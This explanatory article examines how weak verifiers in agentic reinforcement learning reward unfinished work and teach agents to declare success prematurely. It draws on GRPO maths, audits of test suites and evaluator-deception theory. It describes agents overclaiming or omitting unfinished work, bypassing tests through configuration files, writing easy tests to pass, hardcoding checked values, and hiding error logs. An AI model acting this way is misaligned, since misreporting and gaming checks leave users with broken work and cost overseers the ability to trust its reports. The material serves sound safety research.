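# Weak completion checks in agentic reinforcement learning and premature declarations of success

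## How an agent's attempt ends and is scored in training

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt a task, scoring the attempt, and making the behaviour that scored well more likely. Companies that build large language models use it to train agents, which are language models that work on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and reading the results. The agent decides when to stop. An automatic completion check, also called a verifier, then scores what the agent leaves behind.

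Completion checks sometimes reward unfinished work. When they do, training can reinforce whatever produced that work, including the decision to stop early and the claim that everything is done. An agent declares success prematurely when it ends an attempt by stating or implying that an unfinished task is done. A user who reads only the final message cannot tell that the task is unfinished.

### One episode, from task to update

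Suppose an agent must update twelve modules of a program to call other software through a new interface. The episode begins in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that holds the program and the tools for running it. The agent receives the request in plain language. It opens a module, edits it, runs it, reads the error and edits again. The trajectory, the full record of the attempt, includes every action, tool result and message.

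The agent ends its attempt by sending a final message or calling a dedicated tool. The coding agent in Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), for example, has three tools for running shell commands, searching, and editing files. It calls a fourth, Finish/Submit, to end the attempt when it decides that the problem is solved.

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon scores a coding agent's attempt in training after the attempt ends. The training software extracts the agent's changes as a patch, applies the patch to a copy of the original program in a separate sandbox, and runs the tests there. The tests produce a reward, which the system uses to update the model. Since the tests run on the patch, the agent's final message has no effect on the reward. If two agents submit the same code, they get the same reward even if one reports converting all twelve modules and the other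 reports converting only five.

An outcome reward is a single number for the whole attempt, computed from its result. Together AI used the simplest kind, which was 1 if the patch passed a selected sample of tests within five minutes and 0 otherwise. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, gave partial credit. An attempt that satisfied 3 of 12 requested checks scored 0.25, but one that satisfied all 12 and broke a single test of the program's existing behaviour scored 0.

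The reward means little until the training software compares it with other attempts at the same task. Mehta and colleagues drew sixteen tasks at a time and had the model attempt each one eight times. For a group of *G* attempts with rewards *R*₁ to *R*<sub>G</sub>, the group-relative advantage of attempt *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}$$

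An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. If two of eight attempts pass and earn 1 and the other six fail and earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each failing attempt gets about −0.6. The update makes the model more likely to produce the text of the passing attempts and less likely to produce the text of the failing ones.

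The best-known method built on this formula is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that standard GRPO gives the same advantage to every token (word or word fragment) the model generates in a trajectory. The update excludes tool outputs but includes the closing message, so the sentence announcing success gets the same credit as the edit that repaired the code, even if the check did not cover that sentence.

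Because attempts are scored relative to others in their group, a group with identical rewards provides no training signal. Mehta and colleagues calculate that if each attempt has a 10% chance of passing, 43% of groups of eight will be all passes or all failures under a pass/fail reward. At a 5% chance, the share is 66%. Hard tasks therefore often provide no signal, and a wrong acceptance on one of them can stand out. If one attempt receives a reward of 1 and the other seven receive 0, the accepted attempt has an advantage of about +2.6, whether or not the acceptance was correct. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the check accepts, including errors.

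### Test suites, state comparisons and judge models

Test suites are the usual check for code. In the repository tasks of Mehta and colleagues, hidden tests of the requested change fail on the original program and pass on an expert's solution, while a further set checks behaviour that the change must preserve. The agent reads the specification but never sees the tests that grade the requested change. A suite that covers only some of a task's requirements is a partial verifier. In the twelve-module task, the tests exercise five modules, so an attempt that handles those five correctly will pass regardless of what happens to the other seven.

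For agents that book flights or edit records, developers can compare the state of the system before and after the attempt. In *StateForge*, Fei, Xin and colleagues (2026) run a reference solution in a simulated environment and store the resulting changes as a hidden target. In their example, if an agent asked to update Alice's address updates Bob's instead, every tool call succeeds, but the comparison detects that the task failed. It also detects an agent that updates both addresses, which a written list of criteria mentioning only Alice would miss. Their main reward is the number of correct changes divided by the sum of the number required and a penalty for unintended changes. Three correct changes out of four, with one unintended change to another value, would give 3/(4+1), or 0.6.

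Many tasks have neither tests nor a state that is practical to inspect. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note in *OSReward* that hand-written verifiers cover only a handful of curated computer-use tasks and that human annotators cannot keep pace, so developers turn to judge models, which are language models that read and score a trajectory. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) uses a judge for the same reason, after ruling out a state check for every task in a varied set. In the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), which concerns agents that operate phones, the judge receives the goal, all the agent's outputs and actions, and the screen at every step. The training system queries it several times and takes a majority vote. Such a judge receives the agent's own account of its success along with the evidence, a weakness the other two kinds of check do not share.

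Scoring can combine code checks with a judge. In *Agent World Model* (2026), code inspects a database before and after the attempt, and a judge then considers those findings along with the trajectory. The simulated environments sometimes fail independently of the agent, through a timeout or an incomplete update, and the judge can return a verdict of environment error.

A check can err by rewarding unfinished or wrong work (a false acceptance) or by withholding the reward from finished, correct work (a false rejection). The false acceptance rate, *f*, is the probability that unfinished or wrong work receives the reward, and the true acceptance rate, *t*, is the probability that finished, correct work does. Their difference, *J* = *t* − *f*, measures how well the check tells the two kinds of work apart. If *J* = 0, the check does no better than chance.

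False rejections often have mundane causes. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists cases in which a judge missed real success because the change, such as a deleted database item, did not show on the screen. Tests can also be unreliable. Yan and colleagues examined 500 reference patches and found that 15 received different verdicts under different execution conditions, 11 of them when the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic. The same team also found false acceptance on two tasks, where an empty patch passed the tests, so an agent could have earned full reward by submitting without doing any work. Their system rejected both tasks because it checks before training that each task's reference patch passes and that an empty patch fails. A test suite that ignores seven of twelve modules would still pass this screening, because an empty patch would fail it.

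How much harm an error does depends on whether the agent can cause it. Gupta and Joshi show that when errors depend only on whether the work is correct, subtracting the group average cancels *f*, and the learning signal shrinks in proportion to *J* (dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor). But training can reinforce an exploitable false acceptance, because it depends on something the agent can do at will. For example, an agent can very easily leave untested modules alone.

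### How an attempt can end

Finishing a task and recognising that it is finished are separate abilities. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested them separately in *Done, But Not Sure*, using a simulated house where agents saw only camera images and had to end each attempt with a report. An agent might switch on a lamp as asked but keep wandering until it ran out of steps, or report success while the lamp was still off. Two of the models reached the requested state about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of attempts, but the first both reached it and reported it correctly in 37.1% of attempts, and the second in 17.4%.

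Training systems also impose limits. NVIDIA's documentation, *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)*, sets 200 turns and 3,600 seconds for its coding agent. Developers commonly exclude attempts that hit such a limit from the update. Mehta and colleagues do so for attempts cut off by a length limit, and *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) assigns them zero and drops them from the group's statistics. Together AI argues that an agent may stumble on a correct patch without knowing it and then alter random files, and that rewarding the attempt would reinforce this behavior. It therefore rewards an attempt only when the agent deliberately submits. This encourages the agent to test its work before submitting, at least if the check is sound. It also means that an agent on a long task must submit before the limit to receive any reward, even if it hasn't finished.

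A cut-off attempt contains no judgement by the agent about its own work. *CodeActionBench* (2026), which evaluates agents that control robots through code, therefore counts missing claims separately from wrong ones. An agent may instead end an attempt itself because a limit is near. Anthropic's engineers recall in *Scaling Managed Agents* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up tasks prematurely as it approached its context limit, the maximum amount of text it could work with.

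### What counts as a premature success declaration

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, ask whether the trajectory supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task as required, and whether the final report claims or strongly implies that it did. A premature declaration of success occurs when the first answer is no and the second is yes.

| Ending | What happens in the twelve-module task | Premature success declaration? |
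|---|---|---|
| Success | The agent converts all twelve correctly and says so | No |
| Unfinished work, claimed as finished | The agent converts five and reports, or lets the user assume, that the job is done | Yes |
| Admitted failure | The agent converts five and says that seven remain | No |
| Honest mistake | The agent converts and tries out all twelve, but one has a fault that its own tests missed | No |
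| Tampering | The agent alters the tests so that they pass | No, though it may also make a false claim |
| Exhausted budget | A limit stops the agent at module eight, before any report | No |

When an agent's report leaves out unfinished work, the silence counts as an implied claim that the work is done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files. They distinguish three kinds of report from agents that left some files unread: an admission discloses the gap, an omission leaves it out, and an overclaim says that the agent read everything. They class both omissions and overclaims as misleading. Stopping early is not by itself a premature declaration of success. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines premature termination as stopping before the required end conditions hold, which would include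 an agent that gives up partway through a task and says so.

Premature declarations are hardest to distinguish from honest mistakes, since both end with a sincere-looking report and a failed task. *SeekJudge* (2026), a reward system for computer-use agents, instructs its judge to label a completion report a false claim only when the failure comes from something left out, not from an earlier wrong action. Smyth and colleagues avoid this difficulty by comparing the report with the agent's recorded actions, regardless of the quality of the work. Others use broader definitions. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, applies the term false success to any failed attempt that the agent reports as complete in its closing message, and *CodeActionBench* defines an overclaim in much the same way, so their figures include honest mistakes as well as skipped work.

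Tampering requires access to the check or to something it relies on. Yan and colleagues report that an earlier agent had used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests, and their system now strips such files from the patch. An agent can declare success prematurely without any such access. In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes agents that speculated in their reasoning about which tests the evaluation would run, wrote a couple of easy ones, and declared the task done once those passed. They didn't rewrite assertions or hardcode expected values, so a monitor that looks for cheating could miss the behaviour. Fu's account is a practitioner's observation without counts, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

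Fu attributes this behavior to reward-seeking, in which a model acts on beliefs about what its grader rewards. That may be right for agents that reason openly about the tests, but the definition of the behavior does not require reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model can take consistently rewarded actions without any internal representation of reward. If attempts that stop at five modules keep getting positive advantages, the update makes stopping at five more likely, whether or not the model has beliefs about the tests or plans to mislead anyone.

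### The price of each further module

In the twelve-module task, passing the tests gives a reward of 1, and each module the agent converts reduces the reward by 0.02 through step penalties. Real training runs penalize length in several ways. *EnvFactory* (2026) penalizes unnecessarily long sequences of tool calls. Half of the BlueLM-GUI reward is the number of necessary sub-goals divided by the number of steps taken, so it falls as steps accumulate. When it trains an agent to write tests, *ExecCritic* (2026) penalizes successful attempts that run unnecessarily long.

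Mehta and colleagues and Together AI do not directly penalize further work in their rewards. Under Mehta and colleagues' rule, further work is still risky because each additional edit could break an existing test and lose the agent the whole reward.

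## When declaring success pays better than finishing

Another step of work is worthwhile for an agent only if the check gives enough extra reward for the better result to justify the effort. A check that poorly distinguishes finished from unfinished work gives little extra reward for finishing, so a step that is worthwhile under a more accurate check may not be under a weak one.

### The stopping inequality

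Let *p* be the probability, given everything the agent has seen so far, that its work is complete. If the agent declares success now, complete work earns the reward with probability *t* and incomplete work earns it with probability *f*. The expected reward is

$$pt + (1-p)f = f + p(t-f)$$

Suppose more work would raise the probability of completion from *p* to *q*, at a cost *c* measured in units of reward. Declaring success after that work earns *f* + *q*(*t* − *f*) − *c*. The term *f* appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, so continuing pays only when

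$$(q-p)(t-f) > c$$

Suppose a round of debugging raises the probability of completion by 0.10 and carries a penalty of 0.05. Under a perfect check (*t* = 1, *f* = 0), it adds 0.10 to the expected reward before the penalty, so the agent should continue. Under a judge that accepts all finished work and 60% of unfinished work, it adds only 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.04, so the agent does better by stopping. With *t* = 1, stopping becomes the better choice once *f* exceeds 0.5. False rejections also weaken the incentive to continue: a check that accepts no unfinished work but rejects 60% of finished work has the same *J* = 0.4, so the round again adds only 0.04.

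The inequality adapts a standard rule for when a language model should stop reasoning and answer. *OS-Pruner* (2026) trains a policy to continue only when the expected improvement in the answer exceeds the penalty for the extra tokens. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) defines the value of stopping as the answer's correctness minus a penalty per token, and *CaRT* (2025) discounts the reward for each further step. These rules base the reward on the answer itself. When an imperfect check sets the reward, the policy is rewarded for acceptance instead of correctness, so every gain in correctness is scaled down by the factor *J*.

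The comparison covers only the next stretch of work. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which concerns agents that can pay to escalate a problem, points out that such a rule ignores the option value of continuing, because new evidence can improve a later decision. Evidence alone does not change a well-calibrated belief on average, so a self-test by itself gives *q* = *p* and looks worthless, although it is valuable for the repairs that follow.

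Suppose an agent is 80% sure that its work is complete. A self-test reveals any fault but reduces the reward by 0.05. Repairing a fault raises the expected reward by *J*, minus a penalty of 0.10. The test finds a fault 20% of the time, so testing changes the expected reward by 0.2(*J* − 0.10) − 0.05. This is +0.13 under a perfect check (*J* = 1), +0.01 at *J* = 0.4 and −0.01 at *J* = 0.3. At *J* = 0.3, the agent would still gain from repairing a known fault, but testing for one would lower its expected reward.

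### The risk of being cut off

Continuing also risks running into a limit on steps, time or context before the agent declares anything. Let *k* be the probability of that, and suppose that a cut-off attempt earns zero. Continuing then pays only when

$$(q-p)J > c + k(f+qJ)$$

The new term is the chance of a cut-off multiplied by the reward that the agent would lose. If the same round of debugging raises the probability of completion from 0.7 to 0.8, with a 5% risk of a cut-off, the gain under the perfect check is 0.10 and the total expected loss is 0.09, so continuing is still slightly better. Under the judge with *f* = 0.6, the gain is 0.04 and the total expected loss is 0.096, so declaring success now is better. False acceptance discourages further work both by reducing what that work can add and by giving the agent more to lose, since the unfinished attempt is already worth 0.88 if declared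 now.

Training systems do score cut-offs this way. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives zero reward to an episode that reaches the step limit without an answer. *VeriCUA* (2026) trains a judge that can probe a computer's state before deciding whether an agent succeeded, and it gives the judge the lowest reward for using up its probing budget without reaching a verdict. Excluding cut-off attempts from the update, as Mehta and colleagues do, weakens the effect. A cut-off attempt then receives neither the positive advantage it would have earned by passing nor the negative one it would have received for failing.

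Running out of time is a real risk on long tasks. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), timeouts account for most model failures. But limits do not explain all early stopping. Smyth and colleagues chose sets of files that fit within every model's context window, and agents still left files unread.

Agents don't reliably follow the inequality either. In one of Sin and colleagues' puzzles, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and the agent lifts cups until it is ready to answer. With two cups left, a guess is right half the time. Lifting one more cup reveals the answer and reduces the reward only slightly through the time discount, so continuing has the higher expected reward. Yet before training, the models answered on 3 to 68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their own stated belief still included several possibilities.

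These models stopped early before any weak check had rewarded them for it. Training on the final answer did not prevent this, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the evidence supports, and average accuracy ended below that of the untrained models. When Sin and colleagues instead rewarded each decision, using the exact probabilities of the remaining answers, the share of premature answers fell from 76–87% to 44–46%. The inequality therefore describes which behaviour the reward favours, but an agent may behave differently before or even after training.

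### Twelve modules, five of them tested

Suppose the agent in the twelve-module task knows which five modules the tests exercise, and each conversion reduces its total reward by 0.02. Stopping after those five gives 1 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.90, while converting all twelve gives 1 − 12 × 0.02 = 0.76.

After five modules the agent knows that the work is incomplete, so *p* = 0. The unfinished program is as certain to pass the suite as the finished one, so *t* and *f* are both 1 and *J* is 0. Completing the other seven modules would subtract 0.14 from the agent's return and add nothing to the reward. An agent that didn't know which five modules the tests cover would have good reason to finish, since skipping even one at random would save 0.02 and carry a 5-in-12 chance of failing the tests.

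Agents in real training environments can earn full reward without completing the task. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) found such cases among attempts from an unfiltered collection of command-line tasks. Missing checks were one cause, along with leaked answers and faulty reference programs.

Group-relative scoring magnifies the difference. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, four stop after the five tested modules and four finish. The average reward is 0.83 and the standard deviation is 0.07, so the early stoppers get an advantage of +1 and the finishers get −1. If the penalty per module drops from 0.02 to 0.001, the rewards become 0.995 and 0.988, but the standard deviation shrinks with the gap, so the advantages remain +1 and −1. When every attempt in a group passes, even a tiny penalty on work produces a strong signal against finishing. Failed attempts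 would weaken that signal, because the gap between passing and failing would then account for most of the standard deviation.

If the reward doesn't penalize extra work, all passing attempts earn the same reward, and the only thing that discourages finishing is the risk of breaking tested code. If converting each module carries a 2% risk, an agent that converts the remaining seven modules keeps its passing result only 87% of the time.

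### Random errors under group-relative updates

During training, the model chooses between stopping and continuing across thousands of attempts, and the effects of the check's errors accumulate. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out where a model ends up under GRPO when those errors are random.

For one prompt, let *m* be the share of the model's attempts that are bad, meaning incorrect. The average reward is *t* − *Jm*. A good attempt earns *t* on average, which is *Jm* above the overall average, and a bad attempt earns *f*, which is *J*(1 − *m*) below it. With *t* = 0.9, *f* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.6, for instance, the average reward is 0.66, so good attempts sit 0.24 above it and bad attempts 0.16 below. After division by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, the gap between good and bad is *J*/σ. In the simplest case, with one kind of good solution and one kind of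 bad, the share of bad attempts changes at the rate

$$\dot{m} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,[m(1-m)]^2$$

where η is the size of the training step. As long as the model produces both good and bad attempts, every factor apart from *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* alone sets the direction. Bad solutions become rarer when *J* is positive, drift without direction when it is zero, and take over when it is negative. A smaller positive *J* slows learning without reversing it. By Rad and colleagues' estimate, a check with *J* = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one.

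The equation also explains why long tasks are hard to learn from. Even with a perfect check, the model improves about a twelfth as fast on a task it fails 95% of the time as on one it fails half the time. It does not improve at all on a task it never completes, because there is no correct attempt to reinforce.

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems, groups of eight attempts and 1,410 training steps. A test suite checked whether each program was correct, and the researchers flipped some of its verdicts at random to set the error rates. They ran each condition five times and measured the share of 594 separate problems that the model solved on its first try. Before this training, it solved about 12.8%.

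| *J* | False acceptance rate *f* | True acceptance rate *t* | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

Learning changed direction at the predicted value of *J*. At *J* = 0 the model barely changed, and at −0.1 it lost almost all its ability. The limit on answer length may explain part of that collapse. Rad and colleagues note that a deteriorating model may write answers that exceed the limit, and their software gave those answers zero, which would have lowered the effective *J* further.

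At *J* = 0.3, false acceptances did more damage than false rejections. Rad and colleagues link this to how fast errors disappear late in training, but their late-training rates favour false acceptances, the condition that did worse. The σ in their equation, which is the standard deviation of the rewards, fits the result better. For a problem the model gets wrong 87% of the time, σ is about 0.44 if the check accepts 70% of wrong programs and about 0.19 if it rejects 70% of correct ones. Dividing by the smaller σ makes the push towards correct programs more than twice as strong.

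The theory also predicts that noisy runs with positive *J* eventually reach the same accuracy as clean ones. The experiment was too short to test this, as its authors acknowledge. Other evidence is mixed. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although the theory predicts only slower learning at *J* = 0.4. Gupta and Joshi also point out that many training runs penalize a model for moving away from its starting point. Under such a penalty, Rad and colleagues' equations imply that the model settles at an accuracy that depends on *J*, so more training may not close the gap.

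### Errors that an agent can reproduce

Rad and colleagues generated their errors at random. A wrong program's chance of acceptance did not depend on how it was wrong, so the model could not learn to write wrong programs that passed more often. Their derivation makes the same assumption by giving all bad solutions the same expected advantage.

A partial verifier breaks that condition. Suppose that early in training 20% of attempts convert all twelve modules, 10% convert the tested five and stop, and 70% fail because they leave some tested module undone. The suite accepts one in eight of the unfinished attempts, so *f* = 0.125 and *J* = 0.875. As training removes the attempts that fail the tests, those that stop at the tested five make up more and more of the unfinished work, so *f* rises towards 1 and *J* falls towards 0. The initial *J* would give no warning of this, because with that value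 the equation implies that bad solutions should steadily disappear.

Any penalty on further work favours passing attempts that stop at five. Without one, training may favour whichever of the two kinds of passing attempt the model already makes more often. Rad and colleagues show that among correct solutions with equal rewards, GRPO concentrates on whichever was most common at the start. The update depends only on the rewards, so the result should extend to unfinished work that the check always accepts. A model that tends to stop early at the start of training could end up stopping early almost every time.

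Gupta and Joshi say the largest gap in the field is the lack of a matching theory for exploitable errors under group-relative updates. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) supply part of that theory, using plain gradient ascent instead of GRPO. They show that correctness can fall even when the check never rejects correct work. In that case *J* cannot be negative, so the random-error theory would predict progress or, at worst, drift.

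Let *a* be the share of attempts that the check accepts and *h* the share of accepted attempts that are wrong. The share of correct attempts is *a*(1 − *h*). If training raises *a* from 0.50 to 0.60 while *h* grows from 0.20 to 0.40, the average reward improves but correct attempts fall from 40% to 36%. In general, correctness falls while reward rises whenever

$$a\,\dot{h} > (1-h)\,\dot{a}$$

so that the loss from the shift towards wrong acceptances outweighs the gain from higher acceptance overall.

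Moya and colleagues attribute the growth of *h* to two forces. The first is that wrong but accepted attempts contribute to the update in proportion to their share of all accepted attempts, so training reinforces them more strongly as they become more common. The second depends on what the different kinds of attempt have in common. An update that favours correct attempts over rejected ones may favour wrong but accepted attempts even more, which could happen if correct and wrongly accepted attempts both rely on getting the tested modules right. It can also work in the opposite direction and keep *h* from growing.

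They also prove that a developer cannot detect wrong acceptances from the training record alone, because the prompts, attempts and rewards would look the same if every accepted attempt were correct. Even detecting them requires outside information about correctness, such as an audit. A developer therefore cannot tell from the reward curve alone whether *J* is falling.

A threshold for GRPO itself comes from Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*. They asked models whether a Python function was correct. A model could answer that the function was buggy and give an input on which it failed, which a program could confirm, or answer that it was correct, which the reward accepted without checking. On a buggy function, the unchecked answer is a bluff that pays *b* for certain. The honest answer pays *r* with probability *s*, the chance that the model finds a working counterexample.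 In any group that contains both, the update favours honesty when

$$\frac{sr}{b} > 1$$

An honest attempt that fails earns no reward here. This is less favorable to honest work than the stopping inequality, where an agent can still declare success after its extra work falls short. If bluffing always earns a reward of 0.6 and an honest attempt has a 50% chance of earning 1, bluffing has the higher expected reward (0.6 versus 0.5), even when effort carries no penalty.

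Bottman and Oblomkov tested the threshold in seven conditions, using logic problems, code and school mathematics. No run above it ended with honesty collapsed, and some runs slightly below it also avoided that outcome, because practice raised the model's success rate until honest attempts earned more reward than bluffing. To isolate the effect of practice, they compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at the model's initial success rate, whether or not the answers were correct. In nine matched pairs below the threshold, every lottery run collapsed, while five of the nine runs with the checker recovered from an early fall in honesty and ended mostly honest. It therefore matters whether the model improves at the real task early in training, before bluffing replaces its honest attempts.

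In the collapsed models from one of the logic tasks, a simple classifier reading their internal activations could still tell the true cases from the false ones, even though the models' verdicts no longer distinguished them. The experiments used small models that gave a single verdict, so they are weak evidence of how quickly an agent on a long task would learn to declare success falsely. The exact threshold also depends on the algorithm. Bottman and Oblomkov left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation and calculate that restoring it would move the threshold.

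### Evaluators who see only part of the work

A test suite misses work that its tests do not cover. A person or a judge model can also miss work that happened out of view. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare pairs of attempts and the training software infers a reward function from their choices.

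In their model, the agent can see the full state of its environment, but the evaluator sees only observations, such as a log file. A given state always produces the same observation. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened, estimates the value of each attempt and tends to choose the one with the higher estimate, more reliably when the difference is large. The evaluator does not know the agent's policy (how it tends to act), and the training software treats the choices as though the evaluator had seen the full state. Given unlimited comparisons, training then favours the agent whose attempts look best to the evaluator on average.

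Lang and colleagues compare that agent with an ideal agent, which maximises the true value of its work. They prove that if neither is optimal by the other's standard, the trained agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. In deceptive inflation, the trained agent looks better than the ideal agent, and the evaluator overestimates its work by more than the ideal agent's. In overjustification, the trained agent does worse work than the ideal agent, but the evaluator underestimates it by less, for example because the trained agent puts effort into proving what it did.

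In one of their examples, an agent must install Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical computing. A failed NumPy installation adds an error to the log, but a successful one adds nothing by default. An agent that quits after installing Python therefore leaves the same log as one that installed both.

In this example a successful NumPy installation is worth 5 and a failed one −1. If the installation works half the time, attempting it is worth 2 on average, while quitting is worth 0. But an evaluator who sees the silent log and is 90% confident that NumPy is there gives 4.5 to an agent that quit. Attempting the installation appears to be worth only 1.75, because it produces a visible error half the time. In Lang and colleagues' simulation with these probabilities, the trained agent quit after installing Python.

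The evaluator's optimism plays the same role here as *f* in the stopping inequality, since it sets how much credit unfinished work receives. The agent can also install NumPy with detailed logging, which proves success but clutters the log. If the clutter lowers the reward by 1, quitting looks best whenever the evaluator's confidence that a silent log means success exceeds 30%. Below that, the agent switches to detailed logging, so a suspicious evaluator gets clutter it would rather avoid.

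In another example, the agent can hide the error message from a failed installation. The evaluator then cannot tell a hidden failure from an installation the agent never attempted. If a hidden failure carries an extra penalty of 1, honest logging is the agent's better strategy only when the evaluator believes the chance of hiding is above 83%. Raising the penalty to 5 lowers this threshold to 50%. The simulations behind these examples used a handful of states and an artificial evaluator, so they confirm the algebra but don't measure how often trained language models behave this way.

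How well the result applies to a judge model depends on two of the assumptions. The first concerns what the evaluator knows about the agent. An evaluator who knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it would not overestimate its work on average. A judge that stays fixed throughout training is far from that ideal, because it interprets silent logs the same way even as the agent learns to quit early. The second assumption is that observations depend only on the state of the environment, so the theoretical model excludes agents that report on their own work. It covers an agent that quits and lets a silent log imply success, but not one that also makes a false claim to the judge.

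## How much unfinished work test suites and state checks accept

The incentive to stop early depends on how often a check accepts unfinished work. Researchers have begun to measure this for test suites and state comparisons, mostly by looking for incorrect work that passes.

### Wrong patches that pass

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks based on problem reports from open-source Python projects. R2E-Gym is a similar training collection, which Together AI used for its DeepSWE agent. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a language model to write patches that would pass a task's tests without solving the problem. The first version of the audit found such patches for 14 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite this result as 28.5% and also cite a rate of at least 25% for R2E-Gym tasks.

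Rajan has since revised both figures. On three of the 14 tasks, the attacking model had submitted the correct fix, which lowers the rate to 22.4%. The patches that passed on two of the R2E-Gym tasks may also have been correct, so that count is now between 2 and 4 of 16.

The attacking model saw the problem report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch. Rajan ran its patches against the tests, then ran a script that compared each passing patch with the reference patch on 6 to 12 inputs. A patch that behaves differently from the reference may still be a valid alternative, so Rajan also did a second count that included only differences on inputs the problem report mentions.

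| Attacking model | Tasks that accept a patch with any difference | Tasks where the difference affects an input in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference | 32.0% | 10.2% |

These percentages are the share of tasks whose tests accepted at least one wrong patch, so they are not false acceptance rates. They also depend on how hard the attacker tries. One accepted patch returned the exact value the test checked for, and another applied its encryption settings only to the file names in the test.

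Agents trying to solve the task submit fewer wrong patches that pass the tests. Rajan examined attempts that other developers had used as training data because they passed the tests. Models judged between 6.4% and 10.5% of 873 accepted patches that differed from the reference to be wrong fixes, depending on which model reviewed them, and no person checked these labels. One patch was supposed to load all 589 of a project's lexers (components that split code into tokens) but loaded only 400, much like the agent that converts five of twelve modules.

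*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found a higher share. Its stronger tests rejected 19.8% of 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, all from the top 30 agents on the benchmark's leaderboard. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

That agent's scores give a rough estimate of *f* if we assume that the stronger tests judged every patch correctly and the original tests rejected only wrong patches. Under those assumptions, 37.8 of every 100 attempts were wrong and the original tests accepted 16.6 of those, so *f* is about 0.44 and *J* about 0.56. A round of debugging that raises the probability of completion by 0.10 then adds only 0.056 to the expected reward, barely more than the 0.05 penalty in the earlier example.

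Estimates of how many passing patches are wrong depend heavily on the standard of proof. On DeepSWE 1.1, a benchmark that shares its name with Together AI's agent, Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong patches among the 1,344 that passed (0.9%). Rajan reports that another audit of the same benchmark, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts, but it used different models, attempts and confirmation rules.

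Human reviewers apply a broader standard than test suites or state checks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had merged). They rejected some patches because they failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but others because of poor style, so the result does not mean that half of the patches that passed were unfinished.

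### Earlier evidence from short programs

Researchers had already found weak tests in benchmarks of short Python programs, such as HumanEval, which has 164 problems. In 2023 the EvalPlus project expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, and Gupta and Joshi report that this lowered models' pass rates by up to 19.3–28.9%. The original benchmark also had wrong reference solutions for 11% of its problems.

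EvalPlus also extended MBPP, another set of short problems, from about three tests per problem to about 105. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, sampled 16 programs per problem from a small model, and 15.3% of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Zhang then examined all 2,821 such cases from training runs with the same model and found that only 47.6% of the programs were incorrect. In most of the others, the extra tests were at fault because they rejected correct code, used invalid inputs or required a particular convention. For two other models, the share of incorrect programs was 45% and 63%.

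If only half of the apparent false acceptances in Yu and colleagues' study were real, the estimate of *f* for the leading agent would fall from 0.44 to 0.28. An average also hides differences between tasks. In Zhang's sample, about two thirds of the problems showed no false acceptances. On the rest, a wrong program that passes once will pass every time, so *J* can be close to zero on a few tasks even when the average looks good.

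### Requirements that no test covers

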